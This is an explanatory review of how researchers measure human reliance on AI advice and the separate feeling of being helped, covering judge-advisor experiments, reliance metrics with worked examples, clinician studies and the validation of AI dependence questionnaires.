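# Reliance on AI and the feeling of being helped: how each is measured and how to tell them apart

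## What reliance, over-reliance, dependence and perceived help mean

A person relies on an artificial intelligence (AI) system when its output changes what they answer or do. Engineers and psychologists studied this behaviour towards autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots existed. It matters more now that people bring medical questions, schoolwork and program code to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers worry that users will accept wrong answers and, over time, lose the skill or the will to work alone. Users often report that AI makes their thinking easier, faster or better. Those reports describe an experience, while reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other.

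Suppose two shop assistants, Ana and Ben, each have to tell a customer how long the shop accepts returns of a faulty kettle. Both believe the limit is 14 days. They ask the same chatbot and get the same reply, which gives a limit of 30 days and a paragraph of explanation. Ana changes her answer to 30 days, but later says the chatbot was no help, because the reply was long-winded and she could have looked up the policy just as fast. Ben stays with 14 days but says the chatbot was very helpful, because the explanation made him think the rule through and left him surer of his answer.

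Ana relied on the AI and Ben did not, regardless of what either of them says about it. Perceived help (in full, perceived cognitive assistance) is the user's own judgement that the AI reduced mental effort, saved time or improved the result. Ana's is low and Ben's is high. Measured benefit, which is separate from both reliance and perceived help, is the difference in accuracy, time or quality between working with the AI and working without it. If the shop's limit is 30 days, the AI gave Ana a correct answer even though she calls it useless, and it did not improve Ben's accuracy even though he praises it. If the limit is 14 days, the AI reduced Ana's accuracy and left Ben's unchanged. Nobody can do the same task afresh both with and without AI, so researchers usually estimate measured benefit from averages over many people or many tasks.

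What to call the behaviour also depends on the correct answer. If 14 days is right, Ana over-relied by accepting wrong output. If 30 days is right, Ben under-relied by rejecting correct output. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a stricter definition from earlier work, which also requires the person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. This excludes someone who follows everything produced by an AI that happens to be good.

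A person can agree with an AI without relying on it. A third assistant who already thought the answer was 30 days would agree with the chatbot without having been influenced by it, which is why experimenters often ask for an initial answer before they show the AI's. Ben's case is harder to classify because the explanation changed how sure he was but not his answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask whether a user who accepts an LLM's argument but rejects its recommendation has relied on it, and they leave the question open. By the usual test Ben did not rely on the chatbot, but his feeling of being helped may reflect a real influence that the test misses.

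### From misuse of automation to over-reliance on AI

This vocabulary predates today's chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four things people do with automation: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead operators to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have been worth using, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work alongside it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so a person who over-relies on automation is not necessarily at fault.

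*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of both over-reliance and under-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

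Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance on an LLM as relying on it beyond its capabilities, either by accepting incorrect output or by delegating a decision that the user should not have delegated. They stress that over-reliance is an action, not a feeling or an attitude. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Each instance of over-reliance is a single event, whereas they use "overdependence" for a pattern over time, in which a person keeps substituting the AI for their own judgement and learning on tasks they could do themselves. Either can occur without the other. A lawyer who consults a chatbot once and files a brief full of invented cases has over-relied on it but is not overdependent. An accountant who asks a chatbot for every sum and always gets the right answer has accepted no wrong output, but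 may be unable to do the work when the chatbot is unavailable.

From here on, AI dependence means a lasting pattern of turning to AI by habit, or of struggling or feeling distress without it. It often involves cognitive offloading, or handing part of a mental task to something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI. Neither offloading nor heavy use is a sign of trouble by itself. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites critics who object to treating intensive ChatGPT use as a disorder unless there is clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with an AI, describes severe dependence in a cluster of users who consulted it compulsively about medicine, law, parenting and work, and even about whether to shower or eat first. These users were acutely distressed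 at the thought of losing it.

Over-reliance is harder to define for emotional uses because comfort has no correct answer to check against. For AI companions, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) therefore drops the test of wrong output and looks for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or harmful to the user's autonomy. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly propose judging reliance on open-ended tasks in general by whether the user reached the desired outcome. That is sensible for code or a medical decision, but when the user is the only judge of the outcome, measuring over-reliance depends partly on the user's own report and so partly measures perceived help.

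Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment. Providers must supply these systems in a form that helps human overseers stay aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. This wording is broader than the experimenters' definition because it includes automatic reliance on correct output. The Act requires only that overseers be helped to stay aware of the tendency, and sets no limit on how often they may accept wrong output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, notes that such a duty is difficult to enforce and argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the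 oversight obligations are unchanged but now apply to the main group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

### Why trust is not reliance

Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to use it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Trust also differs from perceived help, because it is an expectation about what the AI will do, while perceived help is a judgement of what it has done.

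People also rely on systems they distrust, because doing so saves time or work or because they have no alternative. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students who doubted the AI but used it constantly. One called it terrible at maths and added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The students trusted their teaching assistants, but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, and the students described their own reliance, which nobody observed.

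*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one group of students discussed four reasoning questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. The experimenters revealed the correct answer after each conversation. On a fifth question, the assistant always argued against the student's initial answer, and the students switched to its side in 61 per cent of cases. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because each student had felt especially unsure about the fifth question and the researchers estimated the rate of switching by chance at about 40 per cent across the whole experiment. Still, the students switched more often than chance would explain. Yet they said afterwards that they would probably not follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, rating their likelihood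 of doing so at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

Attitude and behaviour are still related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which means that trust scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A researcher could partly predict reliance from trust scores alone, but would misjudge many individuals.

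### Three ways to confuse reliance with perceived help

Studies often find that people who rely more on AI also say it helps them more. This could happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Most obviously, questions about use and questions about help overlap. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 and included the item "I use AI chatbots to help me and make my life easier". Anyone who fully agrees with that reports both use and help. Agreement with it correlated at 0.30 with calling oneself dependent on AI. The concepts themselves also overlap. The young adults named efficiency, meaning time and effort saved, as one part of dependence. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 software practitioners,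 defines dependence as integrating a technology into routine because of its perceived usefulness, efficiency or necessity. Under that definition, a developer who uses an AI all day and finds it useless counts as dependent only if the work somehow requires it. Questionnaires on AI dependence and on perceived help have the same overlap whenever their items are based on definitions like these.

A general liking for AI can raise both scores even when no single item mixes them, because someone who finds the technology exciting may agree with every item. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, self-described dependence correlated at 0.44 with the belief that much of society will benefit from a future full of chatbots, though that belief is a poor guide to the respondent's own habits. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports two studies in which self-reported willingness to accept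 an AI's help, intended future use and expected gains in performance correlated with one another at between 0.68 and 0.77. These correlations are far above the 0.425 between trust scores and observed behaviour, but the studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. Not all of the correlation between self-reports is bias, since a person who expects an AI to improve their work has a good reason to accept its help.

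Reliance and perceived help can also correlate because the AI is useful. If a system is fast and nearly always right, people who follow it will finish sooner and make fewer mistakes, and if asked, they will accurately report that it helped. Both measures are then working correctly, and they correlate without measuring the same thing, as height and weight do. Measurement error, by contrast, occurs when a score rises for reasons unrelated to the quantity it is supposed to capture, such as when enthusiasm for AI raises a dependence score. Better wording and a separate measure of enthusiasm can reduce errors of that kind, but they would not remove a correlation that comes from usefulness. A researcher who statistically removed that correlation would lose accurate information about the tool.

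In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solved problems with an AI whose help they could request, and those who used the help more often also rated it more highly. This correlation alone does not show why. The help may have been good, and these people got more of it. They may have liked the system from the start, and so both asked for help more often and rated it more generously. Or an early good experience may have led them to ask again, in which case perceived help was a cause of reliance. Telling these explanations apart requires situations in which people can rely on the AI when it isn't useful, or not rely on it when it is, for example because the AI is sometimes wrong.

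### The four combinations

Reliance and perceived help can each be high or low, and ordinary life offers examples of every pairing.

| | Finds the AI helpful | Finds the AI unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| **Relies on it** | A traveller books the itinerary a chatbot suggested and is glad of the evening saved. | A clerk pastes in the summaries from a tool her employer requires, and thinks they add nothing. |
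| **Does not rely on it** | A novelist asks for comments on a chapter, rejects them all, and feels clearer about why the chapter works. | A cook glances at an AI answer above the search results and scrolls past it to a favourite recipe. |

Studies that measure only reliance or only perceived help will group together people who differ on the one left unmeasured. A usage log groups the clerk with the traveller, while a satisfaction survey groups the novelist with the traveller and doesn't detect the clerk's reliance.

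Real people fit the cells less neatly. One self-described dependent user in the survey by Milton and colleagues knew that the chatbot's answers wouldn't help later and explained, "So I use the AI chatbot to just get it over with." This user seems to combine high reliance with low perceived help, but might rate the chatbot high for speed and low for learning, since getting it over with saves time and effort. Researchers therefore have to specify what kind of help they are asking about.

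The table also doesn't show whether the AI was right. The traveller's itinerary may include a museum that closed last year, and someone who relies on a wrong answer and feels well served has little reason to check it. Confidence is different from perceived help, but it gives some idea of how much a feeling can differ from a result. Jones and colleagues recorded confidence for all their participants, including those whose assistant had been right on every earlier question. On the fifth question, average confidence rose from 21 per cent before the conversation to 76 per cent after it, while accuracy went from 51 per cent to 47.

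## Experiments that record an answer before and after AI advice

To find out whether an AI changed someone's answer, researchers usually follow the judge-advisor procedure, which psychologists developed in the 1990s to study how people take advice from one another. The judge makes the decision, and the advisor, a person or a machine, offers a recommendation. The judge answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again.

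Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a typical experiment of this kind online with 348 crowdworkers. Each participant was assigned one of three tasks, which were to judge whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or whether speed daters would want to see a partner again. In each of 50 trials, the participant read a short profile, chose one of two answers and rated their confidence. The screen then showed an AI's prediction with a short explanation, and the participant had to pick out the features the explanation mentioned, to show they had read it. The participant then answered and rated their confidence again. Some participants had one AI advisor and others had a panel of three or five. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, and the participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time.

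Each trial records the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer. Experimenters who know the correct answer can mark each one right or wrong, and the common measures of reliance are different ways of counting the results. Having to commit to a first answer may change how people treat the advice. Experiments that vary whether the first answer comes before or after the advice can test this.

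### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is easy to misread because it includes every case in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer, so it excludes those cases. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, average agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 across the tasks and panel sizes, while average switching ranged from 0.33 to 0.64. In the reoffending task with a single AI, agreement was 0.80 and switching was 0.33, so roughly seven in ten answers must have matched the AI's before participants saw its advice.

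When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way. Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, the AI estimates 60, and the person settles on 55. The weight of advice is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice:

(55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15 / 20 = 0.75

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Ana, who went from 14 days to the chatbot's 30, has a weight of 1, and Ben, who stayed at 14, has a weight of 0. Raees and Papangelis invert this fraction in an appendix to their review. Their version would give 1.33 for the sweets, and it would rise as people moved less toward the advice, so a researcher who copied it would rank participants in reverse.

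Even the correct formula works poorly in some cases. If the first guess is 59 and the advice is 60, changing the guess by one sweet counts as full adoption. If the first guess is already 60, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined. Yes/no questions have no partway position, so researchers use the switch fraction instead.

People generally keep some of their own judgement, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts municipal figures. In rounds with two recommendations, one labelled as coming from the organisation's AI and one from a personal AI, players kept about a third of the weight in their final forecast on their initial judgement. Whether they moved too far or not far enough towards the advice depends on how good it was, which neither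 the weight of advice nor the switch fraction takes into account.

### An example with 100 cases

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Earlier researchers had commonly measured how often people ended up agreeing with correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues objected that these measures, like the agreement fraction, include answers that people already held. They also saw an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone into a mistake and one that repeats a mistake the person would have made alone.

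Their solution was to count only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. If both start with the same answer and the person keeps it, nobody can say from the answers whom the person relied on. If the person abandons an answer that both shared, it is doubtful that they relied on either. The remaining cases give two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases that the person corrects, out of those in which their first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
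- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps their answer, out of those in which their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

In a hypothetical experiment, a person answers 100 yes/no questions before and after seeing an AI's advice. The person's first answer and the advice are both right on 50 questions and both wrong on 10. On 30 questions only the AI is right, and the person switches to its answer on 21 of them. On the last 10 only the person's first answer is right, and the person keeps that answer on 4. Relative AI reliance is therefore 21/30, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40.

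The person's final answer agrees with the AI's in 87 per cent of cases, but this overstates their deference, because the two answers already agreed in 60 per cent of cases before any advice. The AI was wrong in 20 cases, and the person ended up with its wrong answer in 16 of them. They had already given that answer in 10, so the AI misled them in 6. Overall, the person's accuracy rises from 60 per cent to 75 per cent, while the AI alone scores 80 per cent.

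The two new measures need to be read together, because someone who switches more readily, for whatever reason, will correct more mistakes but also abandon more right answers. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task with three AIs, relative AI reliance was 0.90 when the panel was unanimous and 0.46 when it was split, while relative self-reliance was 0.21 when the panel was unanimous and 0.60 when it was split. Unanimity made people follow the panel much more often, including when all three AIs were wrong. Among the initial disagreements, the share of correct final answers was only slightly higher with a unanimous panel (0.57) than with a split one (0.51).

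A single combined score can hide whether people are telling correct advice from incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. There was no measurable difference between the explanations' effect on following correct advice and their effect on following incorrect advice. The paper therefore warns against concluding that the explanations helped people distinguish the two.

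A relative self-reliance of 1 is also not always a sensible target. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to spot, from random errors, which have no pattern. If an AI's errors are all random and it is more accurate than the person on average, the best policy is to follow it every time. In the example, this would raise accuracy from the person's 75 per cent to 80 per cent, but relative self-reliance would be zero. A low score might therefore mean that someone defers to the AI too easily or that they had no way of knowing when to reject its advice.

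### The same outcome under three names

The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed label these outcomes in three ways. Ten use what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the AI's answer with the final one. Another ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which the review calls the appropriateness view. The other two use a dominance view, which focuses on a technology's power over its users' decisions, for better or worse. The table applies all three sets of labels to the 100 cases.

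| First answer | AI | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 50 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 4 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
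| wrong | right | right | 21 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 9 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

Definitions of over-reliance can differ widely. Under the dominance view, the 21 corrected mistakes are a kind of over-reliance, even though correcting them was the most useful thing the AI advice did for this person. The ten shared mistakes count as over-reliance under the traditional view, although the person made all of them before the AI gave any advice.

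The over-reliance rate also depends on the definition. On the traditional view, the person over-relied in 16 of the 20 cases in which the AI was wrong, or 80 per cent. Counting only the cases in which the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one gives 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. A third formula, in the appendix to the review, divides those same 6 cases by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 15 per cent. Two papers could therefore report "over-reliance" rates of 80 and 15 per cent even if their participants behaved identically.

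The review also shows that the evidence is narrow. Twenty of the 22 studies used a procedure with two or more steps, so most of the field records a first answer. But 20 studies relied on novices, usually crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI. A crowdworker who has never assessed a loan application has little reason to defend a first guess about one, and may switch to the AI's answer more readily than a loan officer would. Most of the studies also measured single decisions and did not follow people long enough to see their reliance change, so they can detect over-reliance but provide almost no evidence about AI dependence.

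### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

The person in the example did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more, but they also accepted most of its wrong answers, which suggests they should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in published experiments. They attribute this to a definition of appropriate reliance that mixes two failings. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

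To separate the two, Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the example this is 27 out of 40, or 67.5 per cent. They compare it with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same case and the same two answers and always picks the answer with the better expected payoff. A person over-relies if they follow the AI more often than this ideal, and under-relies if they follow it less often.

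Suppose each correct answer earns one point, and the details of each case let the ideal decision-maker work out whether the person or the AI is right. The ideal decision-maker would then take the AI's answer in 30 of the 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 75 per cent. The next table compares the person's score with what other strategies would earn.

| Strategy | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
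| Always keep the first answer | 60 |
| Switch in 27 of the 40 disagreements, chosen at random | 73.5 on average |
| The person in the example | 75 |
| Always follow the AI | 80 |
| Switch in 27 of the 40 disagreements, chosen perfectly | 87 |
| Switch in all 30 cases where only the AI is right | 90 |

The gap between 90 and 87 is the reliance loss, which comes from switching 27 times when 30 would have been ideal. The gap between 87 and 75 is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. By this measure, the person slightly under-relies on the AI, but four fifths of the loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. They do hardly better than someone who switches at random. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the two sources could add to the better one alone. Here that is 10 points, so the losses are 0.3 and 1.2.

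Whether the person's reliance was appropriate depends on how much the case details reveal about whether the person or the AI was right. If the details gave no clue, the ideal decision-maker would always follow the AI and score 80. The appropriate reliance level would then be 100 per cent, and the person would fall far short of it. In real data nobody knows exactly how informative the details are, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower estimates of the ideal score.

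Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. A general warning about the AI's mistakes wouldn't fix that, because it would lower reliance overall without helping people see which answers to doubt.

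In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that following it blindly would have produced better results than nearly every group achieved. An experiment like this can hardly show whether people add anything to an AI, however carefully the researchers measure reliance.

### How much the AI influenced clinicians

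In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) argue that measures of reliance should also show what difference the AI made. They criticise Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance for leaving out the rejection of wrong advice. That criticism is fair for the reliance level alone, but not for the whole framework, because the discrimination loss grows whenever someone gives up a right answer for a wrong one.

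Their own framework has more than a dozen metrics, two of which are especially useful here. The influence index is the agreement between the person's final answers and the AI's, adjusted for chance, minus the same figure for the person's first answers. The AI decision impact is the odds of a correct answer with the advice divided by the odds without it. In the 100-case example, the odds rise from 60:40 to 75:25, or from 1.5 to 3, so the impact is 2.

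Campagner and colleagues calculated the metrics for four diagnostic studies with more than 300 clinicians, who each gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's.

| | Knee MRI scans | Heart traces | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Changes to the AI's answer, as a share of all cases | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
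| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AI decision impact | 1.06 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 1.21 |

Agreement was almost the same for the MRI scans and the X-rays, but the AI had practically no influence on the radiologists who read the scans and a good deal on the orthopaedists who read the X-rays. The X-ray figures come from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the contrast shows that a high rate of agreement is compatible with almost no reliance in real clinical judgements, as it was in the invented example.

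Campagner and colleagues attribute the MRI result partly to self-anchoring bias, the tendency to reject correct advice in favour of one's own mistake. Their measure of this bias was 6.94 for the radiologists, and values well above 1 count as strong evidence of it. The word "bias" may be too harsh. The radiologists were right in 79 per cent of cases without help and the AI in 80 per cent, so when the two disagreed, each must have been right about equally often. Always adopting the AI's answer would have barely improved the radiologists' accuracy. They could have improved it a lot by recognising which disagreements the AI was right about, but the metric does not show whether they could have done so from the scans.

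The framework also partly captures influence that leaves the answer unchanged. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the person became more confident when both person and AI were right, or less confident when both were wrong. This would include a shop assistant who already thought, correctly, that the limit was 30 days and became surer after consulting the chatbot. It would still miss any boost to Ben's confidence, because he disagreed with the chatbot, and in disagreements only the answers count. The rule also lowers the score when a radiologist is right and certain from the start and stays equally certain, even though the AI had nothing left to improve.

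### What the measures reveal about perceived help

None of these formulas includes a question about whether the AI was helpful, so a technology enthusiast can't raise their switch fraction by agreeing with every flattering statement about AI. The measures therefore avoid the shared wording and general liking for AI that can link questionnaires on dependence with questionnaires on help. If feeling helped leads someone to switch more often, the higher switch fraction reflects real reliance.

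For the same reason, these experiments do not measure perceived help. Ana's weight of advice would be 1 whether she found the chatbot useless or wonderful. The rise in accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent is an estimate of measured benefit, not a report of help, and it is imperfect because people sometimes correct their own mistakes on a second look. Only a comparison group that answers twice without advice can show how often this happens.

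Experimenters can ask about help separately, but often don't. According to the tables in Raees and Papangelis's review, four of the 22 studies asked participants how useful the AI was and five asked how mentally demanding the task was. One study asked both, so 14 asked neither. Even when researchers collect these ratings, they may not compare them with behaviour. In the endoscopy study, clinicians rated the system's usefulness after every video, but none of the metrics in the influence framework uses those ratings.

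Tsuchiya and Baba measured both reliance and perceived help. They gave some three-AI panels human faces, names and a conversational tone. In the dating task, participants with these panels agreed more strongly that the AI could help them complete tasks with less effort, averaging 4.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.30 for the plain panels. No measure of reliance differed significantly. This looks like a change in perceived help without a change in reliance, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared ten ratings in each of three tasks, so one or two such differences could easily arise by chance. The switch fraction also rose a little, from 0.45 to 0.52, and groups of about 30 people are too small to rule out a real increase.

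Feelings and behaviour were more closely connected in an experiment by Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. Participants played a doctor who had to solve logic puzzles to treat as many alien patients as possible in 20 minutes. Those who more often accepted wrong advice reported afterwards that they had put in less effort and felt less pressure. Although reduced mental effort is part of perceived help, these reports don't show that participants felt helped, because the questions were about how much effort they had made, not how much the AI had saved them. A bored participant who clicked through the puzzles would also have reported little effort and little pressure.

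### Conversations, partly correct answers and questions of taste

A change of answer doesn't show which part of the AI's output caused it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which participants could use the AI's recommendation, its explanation or the underlying evidence. Those who said they relied more on the system used its explanations somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26) and tended to use the evidence less. The switch fraction counts someone who took the AI's word the same as someone who switched to the same answer after reading the evidence and making up their own mind.

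The three-answer scheme is harder to apply to chatbots because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, their output is conversational and may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For example, a tenant who asks a chatbot how to recover a deposit may start with no answer, add facts over twenty messages and form a view along the way, so no single moment separates "before" from "after". If the chatbot then drafts a letter that cites the right law but the wrong deadline, and the tenant corrects only the deadline before sending it, they have accepted good advice and rejected bad advice in the same document. An experimenter could score each claim separately but would have to decide how much each one matters, since a wrong deadline may lose the case and a clumsy sentence will not. A score for the letter also would not show who planned, drafted and checked it, which is better studied through records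 of the work itself.

Some questions have no right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, notes that this may be true of much personal and moral advice. If someone is choosing between two job offers, researchers can still compute a switch fraction from the answers before and after the advice. But relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and discrimination loss all require a right answer, so researchers cannot say whether the person switched too readily.

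Even factual questions pose a problem outside the laboratory, because nobody has checked the AI's answers in advance. Swaroop and colleagues suggest partly solving this by planting a few questions with deliberately wrong advice. In their experiment, responses to two well-chosen planted questions predicted with over 90 per cent accuracy whether a participant would be in the more over-reliant half on later puzzles. They expect the same person to behave differently on another task, so the prediction applies only to this one.

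The procedure also shows the advice to everyone, whereas in ordinary life people first decide whether to ask for it. Liu and Sinchaisri included rounds in which players had to take an extra step to consult the personal AI. Some never tried, and others tried but failed to get a recommendation. Weight of advice is undefined for both groups, even though only the second sought the AI's help.

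## Questionnaires on AI dependence and on perceived help

Researchers cannot tell from one changed answer whether someone turns to AI by habit or feels distressed without it, so most who study AI dependence ask people to describe themselves. They measure perceived help the same way, which makes sense because it is the user's own judgement. But the same person then usually provides both scores, by rating two lists of similar-looking statements. Whether the lists measure different things depends on their wording and on how well researchers have checked them.

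### How researchers build a scale

A scale is a list of statements, called items, that people rate. Researchers average the ratings into a score. A typical example is the AI Dependence Scale (AIDep-22), presented in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (2026). Wu, Ni and colleagues first divided dependence into four parts: emotional dependence, functional dependence (needing AI to get tasks done), cognitive dependence (leaving the thinking to AI) and loss of control. They then wrote 26 items, which students rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They adapted the items on emotional dependence and loss of control from scales of mobile phone addiction, and the items on functional dependence from questions about perceived usefulness.

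Five experts rated every item for clarity, relevance and necessity, and the researchers cut four items that largely repeated others. Thirty students tried out the remaining 22 items and explained how they understood them. A review like this removes vague and repetitive items, but it may keep items that measure both dependence and usefulness, because those items are still relevant to dependence.

Factor analysis then finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group is a factor, and an item's loading shows how closely it follows the factor. An exploratory analysis looks for groups in the data, and a confirmatory analysis tests whether the same groups fit new people's answers. Wu and colleagues gave the scale to 400 students and then to another 400 at the same university. The first set of answers formed the four groups they had planned, and the second set fitted that pattern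 well. But researchers choose the factors' names, so a factor called "functional dependence" may measure something else, such as satisfaction with AI.

A scale has discriminant validity if it measures something different from what related scales measure. A common check, the Fornell-Larcker criterion, compares how strongly a factor is tied to its own items with how strongly it correlates with other factors. For AIDep-22, the tie between a factor and its own items was at least 0.73 for every factor, and the highest correlation between two factors was 0.26, so the four factors are clearly distinct. But Wu and colleagues did not compare them with a measure of perceived usefulness, so we don't know whether the scale also measures the feeling of being helped.

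### What high internal consistency leaves open

Nearly every paper on a new scale reports its internal consistency, or how closely the answers to its items agree. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose a researcher mixes ten items about distress without AI with ten about how useful AI is. Two items on the same topic correlate at 0.5, and two on different topics at 0.2. The average correlation over all 190 pairs is 0.34, which gives:

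alpha = (20 × 0.34) / (1 + 19 × 0.34) = 0.91

Researchers generally accept anything above 0.70, so this mixture would pass easily, although nobody could say what its total score meant.

AIDep-22 has a high alpha (0.87), partly because its total score combines 22 items. Its four factors correlate at only 0.21 to 0.26, so each accounts for at most 7 per cent of the variation in any other. For example, students who feel uneasy without AI are only slightly more likely than others to have trouble controlling their use.

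Oleas, Rodas and Alarcón Rubio (2026), in *Academic AI overreliance scale*, surveyed two groups of 437 health sciences students in Ecuador. They expected the scale to have four factors but found two, which they named cognitive reliance and emotional-dysregulated reliance. Both factors were internally consistent (alphas of 0.88 and 0.94), but they correlated at 0.87 and failed the Fornell-Larcker test of distinctness, though they passed another. When the researchers allowed items to load on both factors, the correlation fell to 0.64, so some of the overlap came from items that reflect both.

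Alpha also rises if some people tend to agree with any statement. Including items for which agreement lowers the score can guard against this. Wu and colleagues instead tried to reduce the problem by mixing unpleasant statements, such as feeling anxious without AI, with pleasant ones, such as feeling supported by it. This doesn't work, because agreement with either kind raises the dependence score, so a student who agrees with everything gets the maximum score.

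The LLM-D12, a 12-item scale of dependence on LLMs, has one reverse-scored item, about using the LLM solely as a tool. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, tested the scale on 387 people in Turkey and found that answers to this item barely correlated with answers to the others. They removed it, which raised the alpha of its subscale from 0.81 to 0.88. This was reasonable, since reversed wording often confuses people, but the item was also the scale's only safeguard against habitual agreement.

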